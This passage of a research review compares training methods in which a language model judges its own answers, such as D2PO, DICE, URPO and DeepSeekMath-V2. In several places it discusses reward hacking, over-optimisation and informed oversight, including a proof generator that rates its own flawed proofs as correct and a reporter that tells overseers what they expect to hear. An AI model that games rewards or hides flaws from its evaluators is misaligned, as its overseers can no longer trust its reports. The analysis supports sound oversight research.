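An answer can get a high gold reward on these tasks without being good. One prompt for Unique Nouns asks for a time-tracking app, and a sampled answer that is only a string of nouns gets a gold reward of 40. The tasks test only whether a discriminator can track an arbitrary standard as the policy's answers change, not whether people would like the answers.

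In the fifth, more realistic setting, the policy answers prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and the gold labels come from either GPT-4 or Eurus, an open reward model. The table gives the budgets, with the number of policy examples calculated from the settings for each training step.

| Task | Policy model | Gold labels | Policy examples | Examples per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
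| Word Collector | OPT, 125 million parameters | 4,000 | 64,000 | 16 |
| Unique Nouns | OPT, 125 million | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Contrastive Distillation | OPT, 125 million | 2,000 | 64,000 | 32 |
| Math | OPT, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | Tulu 2, 7 billion | 500 | 6,400 | 13 |
| UltraFeedback, Eurus labels | Tulu 2, 7 billion | 3,000 | 48,000 | 16 |

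OPT is a family of open language models from Meta, and its 125-million-parameter version was very small even when the paper appeared in 2024. Tulu 2 is a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper compares discriminators only on the four synthetic tasks, which use models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

### Gains over gold labels alone

The main measure was the average gold reward on 200 held-out prompts, plotted against the number of gold labels used and averaged over three runs. The experiments compared D2PO with ordinary DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs and with two versions of online DPO (OPO). One version uses a frozen reward model to label the answers, and the other uses gold labels for every pair.

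The methods that collected all their preferences in advance did much worse than those that collected labels during training, even when they had far more data. D2PO improved on OPO with gold labels on three of the four synthetic tasks. On Word Collector, D2PO needed about 100 gold labels to reach the reward that OPO reached with 300. On Math the advantage was unclear.

The gain might have come from updating the policy more often, since silver labels give it many more examples to train on. To check this, the researchers let OPO reuse its gold labels. With 4,000 labels on Word Collector, one pass over each batch gave a final reward of 12.1, four passes gave 16.2, and eight gave 12.3. Sixteen passes, which gave OPO as many training examples as D2PO, reached only 2.1. Mixing in older gold-labelled pairs did not help. Fresh answers with imperfect labels apparently helped the policy more than extra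 passes over old answers with perfect labels.

On UltraFeedback, D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives within the budget of 500 GPT-4 labels, which cost $60 per run. The researchers called this initial evidence. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the trained policies' win rates ranged from about 6% to 10% with no consistent pattern, so the gains in gold reward did not carry over to an evaluation the policies had not trained on.

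The researchers attributed the weakness of frozen reward models to the change in the policy's answers. At points throughout training, they sampled pairs of answers from the current policy and measured how often the reward model and the gold reward preferred the same one, excluding ties. The frozen reward model's accuracy generally fell, especially on Word Collector and Math, and was at times about 50%, no better than guessing. The discriminator that kept receiving gold labels stayed above chance and became more accurate on some tasks, despite training on much less data. With Eurus as the gold source, it beat the frozen model early in training, but by a smaller margin.

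In the same measurements, the policy's own implicit reward often ranked the policy's answers less accurately than the updated discriminator did, even as the answers improved. The policy had trained on thousands of the discriminator's labels by then, so learning to produce answers that score well evidently did not make it equally good at ranking them. This fits the Pythia experiments, where a DPO policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of its summaries.

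### Three discriminators compared

Because the method only needs a score, the team could swap the discriminator and leave everything else alone. They tested three:

- A reward model, trained on gold pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This is the standard version of D2PO.
- A separate model trained with DPO on the same gold pairs. It starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, and its implicit reward supplies the silver labels, but it never writes any of the answers.
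- The policy itself. Its implicit reward labels its own answers, and it then trains on those labels.

All three used the same total amount of data. The reward model and the separate DPO model performed about equally well overall. When the policy served as its own discriminator, it failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math, and its Math runs were so unstable and scored so low that the researchers left them out of the plot. It also did poorly on Word Collector, but it beat both separate discriminators on Contrastive Distillation.

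The separate DPO model also labels answers with an implicit reward, and it worked. A comparison of only a reward model and the policy could not have ruled out that implicit rewards are bad at labelling. On these tasks, then, the failures came from something about using one model as both policy and labeller, not from the formula for the score.

The result on Contrastive Distillation is harder to explain. Its gold reward and an implicit reward both compare the probabilities that two language models give to a text, so a policy's own probabilities may be a better guide to this reward than to the number of nouns in an answer. Nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers also found that even on this task, training failed when gold labels made up a smaller share of the data.

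### How silver labels could contaminate the judge

Singhal and colleagues suggested that the self-judging policy fails mainly because it trains on its own noisy silver labels, which makes it worse at ranking answers and so more likely to produce further wrong labels. A separate discriminator may also produce wrong labels, but those labels train only the policy.

A small calculation, which is only an illustration and not a result from the paper, makes the difference concrete. Take one right answer and one wrong answer to the same prompt. Let m be the amount by which a model scores the wrong answer above the right one. Each label changes m by one step along the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 1:

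- A label favouring the wrong answer adds 1 / (1 + exp(m)).
- A label favouring the right answer subtracts 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose m starts at 0.2, a slight preference for the wrong answer, and sixteen silver labels arrive for each gold one, as on most of the D2PO tasks. The self-judging policy prefers the wrong answer, so its first silver label favours that answer and raises m by 0.45, to 0.65. The second raises it by 0.34, to 0.99. The steps get smaller as the policy grows more confident, but they all raise m.

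In the other arrangement, a separate discriminator also starts at 0.2 and trains only on the gold label. Its policy trains on everything.

| Value of m | Self-judging policy | Separate discriminator | Policy it labels for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After 16 silver labels | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| After 1 gold label | 1.8 | −0.35 | 1.8 |
| After 16 more silver labels | 3.1 | −0.35 | −2.6 |

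Up to the gold label, the two policies are equally wrong, since the separate discriminator has been mislabelling answers too. The gold label reduces m by nearly 1 in both policies, which is too little to reverse their preference. But the separate discriminator was only slightly wrong, so the one label corrects it. Its next sixteen silver labels favour the right answer, and the policy comes to prefer that answer too. The self-judging policy still prefers the wrong answer, so it keeps labelling that answer as better. If the cycle repeats, its m settles between about 2.3 just after each gold label and 3.2 just before the next, and never becomes negative.

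Whether a self-judging policy can correct itself depends on the ratio of silver to gold labels. After one silver label, one gold label is just enough to reverse the preference, leaving m slightly below zero, but after two it is not enough. The policy could therefore correct itself with one gold label for each silver one, but not with one for every sixteen.

The starting point also matters. If m had started at −0.2, the same sixteen self-assigned labels would have taken it to −2.8, strengthening a correct preference. Self-labelling amplifies whatever the policy already prefers, so it helps a model that is usually right and harms one that is near chance or consistently wrong on some kind of answer.

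The calculation is deliberately harsh because it assumes that all sixteen silver labels concern the same comparison, or comparisons so similar that an update to one changes them all by the same amount. In practice, silver labels cover many different pairs, and unrelated errors partly cancel out. Contamination requires errors in the same direction, such as a consistent preference for longer answers or for a particular word.

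### How quickly each discriminator adapts

A separate discriminator is only useful if a few gold labels are enough for it to adapt to the policy's latest answers. An appendix to the paper tests this with a reward model and a DPO model that had trained on the same initial pairs and ranked held-out pairs of that kind equally well. The researchers trained both further on either 5 or 50 preferences over answers from the first 6.25% of a D2PO run. They repeated this with five random samples and tested each resulting model on 250 preferences from the same stretch of the run and 250 from the next 6.25%.

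Each cell of the table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first for the same stretch and then for the next one.

| Discriminator | New labels | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Unique Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 0 | 56 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |
| DPO model | 5 | 56 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |
| DPO model | 50 | 56.5 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |
| Reward model | 0 | 60 / 57 | 43 / 53 | 48 / 48 |
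| Reward model | 5 | 61 / 59.5 | 57 / 57 | 56.5 / 56 |
| Reward model | 50 | 62 / 60 | 57 / 55 | 56 / 56 |

The DPO model hardly changed, even after 50 labels. On two of the tasks, the reward model improved by 8 to 14 points after only five labels, at least on pairs from the same stretch, and another 45 labels added almost nothing. The researchers suggested that a reward model adapts faster because it only ranks answers, whereas a DPO model's score also depends on how it normalises for answer length. They described the evidence as initial and inconclusive. A test set of 250 pairs has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

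These results are hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which the separate DPO model did about as well as the reward model. One possible explanation is that a full run supplies 1,000 to 4,000 gold labels, enough for a slow learner to catch up. Another is that the policy may not need a discriminator that learns quickly, as long as the silver labels are better than chance on average.

The accuracies are also low. Even the best discriminator in the table ranks only 62% of pairs correctly, so more than a third of its silver labels would be wrong at this stage. A policy can still learn from such labels if the errors are scattered, since the correct labels outnumber them. A policy that judges itself would start from a position like that of the DPO model, which did worse than chance on the next stretch of answers on Unique Nouns. That fits the contamination hypothesis. The Contrastive Distillation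 result fits less well, because the DPO model ranked only 44% of pairs correctly there, but self-judging produced the best policy. The DPO model's accuracy may be a poor guide to the policy's, because the policy keeps training during a real run and the DPO model in this test barely does.

### What the comparison leaves open

Unlike the separate DPO model, the self-judging policy shares its weights with the model that writes the answers and trains on silver labels as well as gold ones. Under the contamination hypothesis, the labels cause the problem, but the shared weights might cause it in some other way. For example, a policy learning to write answers with more nouns might lose some ability to compare answers, even if every label were correct.

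A fourth discriminator, with its own weights but trained on both gold and silver labels, could separate the two explanations. If contamination is the problem, it should fail about as badly as the self-judging policy did, despite its separate weights. If it succeeded, the weights would matter more than the labels. The paper doesn't include this test. Its separate DPO model shows only that separating both the weights and the labels is sufficient on these tasks.

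The separation is also limited because the separate DPO model and the policy start from the same fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore does not test whether a discriminator from a different family would do even better.

The self-judging policy scores answers with the probability ratio from DPO and is never prompted to grade them. Singhal and colleagues chose this ratio because it gives usable scores even for models that grade poorly when prompted, as a 125-million-parameter model surely does. A large model that can explain what is wrong with an answer has a source of judgement that this experiment left out. The self-judging policy's failures are therefore weak evidence about systems in which a capable model grades its own answers in words.

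The comparison gives limited evidence about over-optimisation because the paper plots gold reward against the number of gold labels, whereas the scaling laws plot it against the policy's distance from its starting point. A self-judging run that ends with a low gold reward might have improved and then declined, as an over-optimised policy does, or it might never have improved. The appendix plots KL divergence over time for D2PO and for OPO with gold labels, and the two are of the same order of magnitude. It has no such plot for the self-judging runs, so how they would compare at equal KL is unknown.

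### Is the implicit reward the problem?

None of the closest later experiments repeats the three-way comparison, but several test parts of it. Lin and colleagues trained a better policy with labels from an explicit reward model than with labels from an implicit one, which appears to conflict with D2PO's finding that the two do equally well. But they never updated either reward, so the result depended on how well each generalised to new answers, where they had found implicit rewards weaker. In D2PO, both discriminators keep receiving gold labels on the policy's current answers, which may make up for that weakness.

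Lin's frozen implicit reward came from the first DPO policy, so by the second round it was a different model from the policy and could not become contaminated in the way Singhal and colleagues describe. The policy trained on the frozen reward's labels gained much less than the other policy but did not collapse, which is at least consistent with Singhal and colleagues' account.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disproves the idea that implicit rewards are weak because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. It attributes this idea partly to the D2PO paper.

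The proof uses the fact that the implicit reward measures a change in probability. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, a model doesn't have to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both set to 1, that factor is about 2.72. A model that starts out producing a correct answer once in a million attempts could therefore learn to rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

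The researchers demonstrated this on a task where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one. Each prompt describes a graph, and the model must recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained through its implicit reward, picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs but generated no correct routes itself, even for graphs it had trained on. An explicit reward model picked the correct route in 98.0% of unseen pairs.

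Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too heavily on the exact words of an answer. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An explicit reward model instead computes rewards from internal representations, which similar answers tend to share. The team trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models held up better when the test answers were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the implicit models did as well or better.

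This may also help explain why the separate DPO model performed similarly to the reward model in D2PO. Word Collector and Unique Nouns reward particular words, so a discriminator that is sensitive to individual words is at little disadvantage there. The reward model might have a clearer lead in chat, where two answers can be equally good yet share almost no words. The D2PO paper compares the three discriminators only on the synthetic tasks, so it doesn't test this.

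### Self-labelling with more gold data

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a separate discriminator. Its method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers and uses its implicit reward to select the best and the worst. The policy then trains on those pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats with the new policy as the judge. As in D2PO's self-judging arm, no separate network scores the answers.

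The team trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for two rounds of 300 steps each. Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 12.7% to 19.0% after one round and 20.7% after two. The Llama model's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. Continuing to train on the original preference pairs helped the Llama model far less, and it cut Zephyr's win rate to about 5% after two rounds.

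The toy calculation suggests that two differences between DICE and D2PO's self-judging arm should matter. First, DICE's judge had already trained on UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 labelled pairs, while D2PO's policies had trained on 1,600. Second, DICE trains on a mixture of original preference pairs and self-labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues tried several mixtures on Zephyr and got the best results with half of each. They warned that a model trained only on self-labelled pairs may keep reinforcing its current belief and forget what it had learned. D2PO's self-judging policy had about one gold label for every 16 or 32 of its own.

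In the first round, a length penalty was a more important safeguard than the gold data. Without the penalty, the answers that the implicit reward preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. With a small penalty on each character, they were 21 characters shorter. With self-labelled pairs only, the penalty raised the first-round win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Adding the half share of gold data then raised it only to 19.0%. Self-labelling would amplify a consistent error such as length bias. The researchers knew to look for this one, but a bias they did not suspect would have stayed in the labels.

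Chen and colleagues also trained an explicit reward model on the same data as the DPO policy and from the same starting model, then compared its preferences and those of the policy's implicit reward with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the policy's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, the explicit model on 62.4%, and a reward model trained on 555,000 preferences on 65.6%. This is the opposite of what Lin's team found, and Chen and colleagues conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage when it evaluates its own model's answers.

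The comparison probably favours the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, which paired the answers that the implicit reward, after the length penalty, had ranked highest and lowest out of 16. That reward therefore scores the two answers in each pair very differently, whereas the other reward models may score them almost the same. Random pairs would be a fairer test. The standard error on each figure is about 2 percentage points, so the lead over the larger reward model could also be partly due to chance. The team compared only the judges' labels and did not train a policy on the explicit model's labels to see which judge led to better answers.

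DICE also stopped improving after three rounds, and Chen and colleagues note that training can collapse if the initial implicit reward is poor. D2PO updates its labels over hundreds of short cycles on most tasks, so a self-judging policy has many more chances to compound an error. Together, the two experiments suggest that a policy can label its own answers for a few rounds if it starts with good judgement and keeps returning to gold data, and that it needs more outside correction when its initial judgement is worse or it returns to gold data less often.

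### Labels without a reward model

A developer could also avoid silver labels and train the policy directly on each new gold label. This requires neither a separate discriminator nor a policy that judges itself. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using Gemma models with 9 billion parameters, more than 70 times the size of D2PO's smallest policies. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choices of human annotators.

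Their main method resembles D2PO. For each of 64 prompts, the policy generates 16 answers and the simulated annotator compares two of them. The reward model, a second copy of the 9-billion-parameter network, updates on those choices. The policy then trains on pairs of answers to the same prompts and to 64 new prompts that have no annotator choices. The reward model alone determines which answers to favour. A single choice by the annotator can therefore affect many updates to the policy, as a gold label does in D2PO.

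The researchers also tried several methods that update the policy directly from the choices. The best of them did somewhat better than standard RLHF on data collected in advance, but the researchers described these methods as not competitive with the one that used a reward model. This supports the first half of the D2PO result at a much larger scale, namely that when gold labels are scarce, a discriminator that learns from them and labels further answers is useful. It does not test whether the policy can be the discriminator, because the versions without a reward model never labelled their own answers. The researchers report the best result they could get from each approach, so the size of the gap also depends on how much effort they put into tuning the weaker one.

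## One network trained both to answer and to judge

In D2PO's self-judging arm and in DICE, the policy's scores for its own answers were a by-product of learning to write them. Joint training instead teaches the same weights both to write answers and to judge them, with separate labels for judging. A steady supply of gold labels for judging should limit contamination from silver labels, but every update meant to improve the answers also changes the judge.

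### A shared network with two outputs

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried using a single GPT-2 network with one output head for writing and one for scoring. They hoped that what the shared layers learned from policy training would also help with scoring and make the reward model harder to exploit. Sharing would also save computation, since one pass through the network could serve both roles.

The researchers tried several times to train one network both to answer and to judge, but could not make it work. They blamed the imbalance in data, because the policy had 2 million episodes and the reward model only 60,000 labels, a ratio of 33 to 1.

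The settings of their separate networks show why this ratio causes trouble. For summarisation, the reward model went through its labels only once, to avoid overfitting, which took 1,875 updates in batches of 32. The policy made four updates on each batch of 512 episodes, or about 15,600 in total. In a shared network, each of those policy updates would also alter the layers that feed the scoring head. Without further training, the head's scores would drift, because those layers would no longer produce the outputs it was trained on. Matching every policy update with a reward update would keep the head in step with the layers, but it would repeat each label about eight times. The network could then overfit the labels, which matters because the policy keeps producing new answers.

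With separate networks, the team could avoid this problem by starting each new reward model from the original language model. Resetting a shared network this way would also erase the policy.

The paper describes the failure in two paragraphs, without measurements. It is therefore evidence that sharing one network between answering and judging is hard when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence against sharing in general.

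### URPO: judging as another writing task

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the second head in *URPO*. Their model takes a question and several answers and generates a score for each answer as text. Answering and judging are then both text generation, so one algorithm can train both.

That algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Because only differences within the group matter, adding five points to every score would change nothing, so a policy that scores itself cannot gain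 by raising all its scores equally.

Each URPO training batch contains 256 prompts of three kinds, with eight outputs for each prompt:

- **Checkable problems.** The model solves a maths or coding problem, and a program checks the solution. The reward comes from ground truth.
- **Labelled preferences.** The model scores several answers whose correct ranking the dataset already records. The reward is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Four answers form six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This reward also counts as ground truth, although AI models supplied some of the rankings.
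- **Open-ended prompts.** The model writes eight answers, then reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Its own scores are the rewards, with no outside check.

In the main run, the three kinds of prompt appear in equal numbers, so two-thirds of the prompts have an outside reward. There is one labelled judging exercise for every open-ended prompt, compared with one label for every 33 episodes in the work by Ziegler's team. The model gets no reward for the scores it gives its own answers, so it learns to judge only from the labelled preferences.

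Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model would get some practice at judging before its scores counted. They also set the KL penalty to zero to encourage exploration.

### URPO against a separate judge

For comparison, the team trained a separate generative reward model on the same preference data, using the same written scoring format. They froze it and had it score the open-ended answers while GRPO trained the policy. A program still checked the maths and code answers. The table gives the final scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average accuracy on six maths tests.

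| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths, separate judge | Maths, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on instructions | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO led on AlpacaEval in all four settings, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Its maths lead was 3 points in one setting, 1 point in another and close to zero in the other two. Much of the 3-point lead comes from small tests. On the 2025 AIME, a school competition with 30 problems, URPO's 5-point advantage is one and a half problems.

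The two arms differ in two ways. URPO's policy scores its own open-ended answers, and it also trains on preference data that only the reward model saw in the other arm. Practice at comparing solutions may make a model better at writing them, however they are scored. That could explain the maths gains, since a program scored the maths answers in both arms. The paper doesn't include a third arm to separate the two effects, in which a policy would train on all three kinds of data while a frozen reward model scored its open-ended answers.

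URPO also does not measure over-optimisation. It reports final scores, without tracking the model's self-assigned scores against an outside standard during training. One of its baselines, a policy trained against a conventional reward model, finished with 36.40 on AlpacaEval, below the untrained base model's 41.61. As with D2PO's self-judging runs, it is impossible to tell from the final score alone whether the policy improved before it declined. URPO's score may also have peaked before training ended.

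The paper also reports that URPO produced a better judge than the separate reward model it replaces, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers. But the 85.15 came from a version trained without open-ended prompts, which never rewarded itself and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The version trained on preferences and open-ended prompts but no checkable problems is a fairer test of whether self-scoring damages the judge. It scored 84.70 on RewardBench, still above the separate reward model, so self-scoring did no visible harm to its judgement. A version trained without the labelled preferences scored 62.39, against 57.22 for the untrained model.

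Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from its own signals alone. Their method also needs a reasonably capable starting model. Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B base model became unstable and collapsed, so they switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

### Sharing the criteria but not the marking

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, give the answering model only part of the judging. In their method, RLCER, one Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters solves maths problems and writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good reasoning. One criterion might be that the solution avoids tangents. A separate, frozen model decides whether each solution meets each criterion.

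RLCER then uses the known answers to decide which criteria count. For each question, the policy writes several solutions, and the frozen model marks all of them. RLCER keeps a criterion only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct. If three correct solutions and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and RLCER keeps it, but if two of each meet it, the correlation is zero and RLCER discards it.

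A solution earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for meeting the criteria that count. The rubric-writing role is rewarded with the share of its criteria that passed the test. Both rewards update the same weights.

The test stops some kinds of reward hacking from being rewarded. Suppose correct solutions usually end by checking the result, so one criterion is that a solution ends with a check. The policy might learn to add a meaningless check to every solution. The criterion would then no longer distinguish between solutions, and meeting it would bring no reward.

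In an experiment without the reward for useful criteria, the criteria stayed easy. The solutions' rubric reward climbed during training, but the correlation between meeting the rubrics and being right stayed flat. Rising scores from criteria that grow no more informative are a warning sign of over-optimisation. Accuracy did not collapse, though, because correct answers still earned a reward, and the policy did better than one trained on final answers alone. With the reward for useful criteria, the correlation rose and the rubric reward became harder to earn.

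Compared with training on final answers alone, the full method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 32.5% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. The smaller model gained less, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME did not change. Sheng and colleagues did not compare their policy with a separate rubric writer, so these gains show that the rubrics help, but not that the policy should write them. The method also depends on problems with known answers, and they leave other domains to later work.

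### Separate weights that train together

Despite its name, *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) gives each of its three policies its own weights, though all start from the same model. A planner invents problems, a solver writes eight solutions to each with the help of Python, and an evaluator writes four short programs that accept or reject solutions. The solver's reward is the share of working programs that accept its solution. The policies train in turn, each while the other two stay fixed.

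The evaluator has no access to known answers. A fixed program makes five corrupted versions of each solution, for example by changing a 2220 to 2200. The evaluator's reward is 0.4 times the share of original solutions that its program accepts, plus 0.5 times the share of corrupted versions that it rejects, minus a small penalty for repeating earlier code. Accepting everything therefore earns at most 0.4, rejecting everything earns at most 0.5, and accepting every original and rejecting every corrupted version earns up to 0.9.

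This reward treats the solver's original solution as correct. If the solver answers 2200 and the true answer is 2220, a program that accepts 2200 and rejects every alteration still gets the full reward. The paper reports 84.2% accuracy for the evaluator, but this measures how well it tells original solutions from corrupted ones, which is easier than telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Although the evaluator has separate weights, its labels are not independent, because some of its training signal comes from the policy it judges.

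The corrupted solutions keep the evaluator useful. Without them, average accuracy on seven maths tests fell from 56.4% to 51.6%. In another experiment, training the evaluator instead of freezing it added 3.3 points on average. The full system beat Agent0, the strongest competing method, by 3.7 points on maths with the same 4-billion-parameter model. Agent0's solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers, which can reinforce a mistake most of them share.

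Comparing RLCER with UnifiedPlayers doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the two differ in too many other ways. RLCER uses known answers and grades the reasoning with a frozen model, whereas UnifiedPlayers relies on corrupted solutions and generated programs. None of the main comparisons in *UnifiedPlayers* tests one set of weights in all three roles.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence on one of the main reasons for sharing a network, which is that a shared judge keeps up with the policy. Its reward model is a separate network with 1.5 billion parameters that trains alongside a policy of similar size. The reward model reads the question, the known answer and the policy's solution. After each policy update, it trains on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution.

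Cooper finds the correct solution with a rule-based checker that compares final answers. When the checker accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it rejects 37% of correct solutions, often because the answer is in an unusual format. Cooper therefore relies on the checker's acceptances and ignores its rejections of the policy's solutions. To get the wrong solution, Cooper has a helper model rewrite the correct one so that it reaches a wrong answer, then uses the checker to confirm that the answer is wrong.

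This experiment, unlike URPO, tracked both the reward and the true accuracy. With a frozen reward model, the reward for a Qwen2.5 policy jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120, while its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Its average accuracy on five maths tests was 38.5% before training, 24.8% after training against the frozen reward model and 42.7% after training with Cooper. So a separate judge can keep up with the policy if it has reliable labels. But training with the rule-based checker alone brought the policy to 42.2%, only half a point below Cooper.

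### What a shared judge knows

Sharing a network might still help with a problem that frequent updates cannot help with. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was part of Ziegler's 2019 team, calls it the informed oversight problem. An overseer must evaluate an agent's action, but the agent may know things about the action that the overseer doesn't. For example, an overseer might want an AI to create original art but be unable to tell original work from plagiarism. An agent that copies an obscure painting gets a high score, and if copying is easier than inventing, training will favour copying.

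The overseer in this example may judge most art well, but the agent needs to know more than the overseer in only one area to earn undeserved high scores, and training for high scores tends to find such areas. A smaller or less knowledgeable reward model can therefore mislead the policy even if its average accuracy is high. If the policy and the judge share weights, the judge has also memorised any painting that the policy has memorised, so it could recognise a copy.

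The LessWrong entry on *informed oversight* considers a more direct remedy, in which the overseer sees the agent's thought process as well as its action and so can use all the agent's information. But the overseer must then understand how the agent's thinking works, which is difficult. A shared network gives the judge some of the agent's information, because both roles use the same internal representations. URPO's judge, however, reads finished answers in a fresh prompt. It has what the policy learned in training but lacks anything the policy computed while writing and left out of the text, such as a sign that it had guessed a date.

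### Why knowledge is not enough

A judge that could recognise the copied painting will not necessarily mark it down, because URPO rewards the judging role for agreeing with labelled rankings. If annotators preferred the copy because they didn't recognise it as one, the judge earns a higher reward, based on Kendall's tau, for ranking it first. Training then pushes the judge to ignore the information the network could have used to detect the copy.

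The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest on getting models to report what they know, discuss an extreme form of this called the human simulator. This reporter works out what a human would believe and gives that as its answer. Its reports differ from honest ones only where people are wrong, which is where an overseer most needs the model's knowledge.

Ordinary labels can reward the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on 60,000 labels, and it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A shared judge trained on those labels would learn the same shortcut, whatever else the network had learned about summaries.

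Another approach is to reward the policy for explaining its answers. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines Christiano's idea of training an agent on the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. The two parts conflict when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. For example, if admitting that it copied a painting lowers the evaluation by 1 point and an informative explanation adds 0.3, the agent scores higher by leaving the admission out.

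Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their system writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the team trained a verifier to predict those scores. The proof generator starts from the verifier's weights and is then trained with the verifier's scores as its reward. In later rounds, a new verifier starts from a version that combines both skills. The two roles therefore share weights at each handover, but not during training.

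Even so, a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, including when the verifier easily found flaws. The paper doesn't establish whether the generator could no longer find the flaws or did not report them.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues made accurate self-assessment part of the reward. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the total and the self-assessment for 0.24. The self-assessment is rewarded only if its score matches the verifier's and the issues it lists are real. The table shows the rewards in the four extreme cases, assuming the written analysis is otherwise perfect.

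| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator now gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw before it finishes. This incentive depends on a verifier that the generator cannot alter as it trains. If the generator's own scores had been the only reward, it would have received the highest reward by calling every proof correct.

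The verifier needed a similar correction. At first, its reward depended only on matching the experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward for a correct score while inventing flaws to justify it. The team trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding its assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier predicted scores.

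The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. This is good evidence that one model can learn both to write proofs and to judge them well, although the team did not compare it with a version that used separate weights for the two roles throughout.

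The last two rounds of training used automatic labels instead of human ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and repeated meta-verification checked any flaws it reported. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof received a label of 1. An error that the verifier always misses would therefore enter the next round's training data as a correct proof. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

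The risk grows as people check fewer of the labels. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research. Because these systems share weights, data and training, their errors may be more correlated than those of human researchers, and optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Running one verifier many times catches its occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

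## Models prompted to grade their own answers

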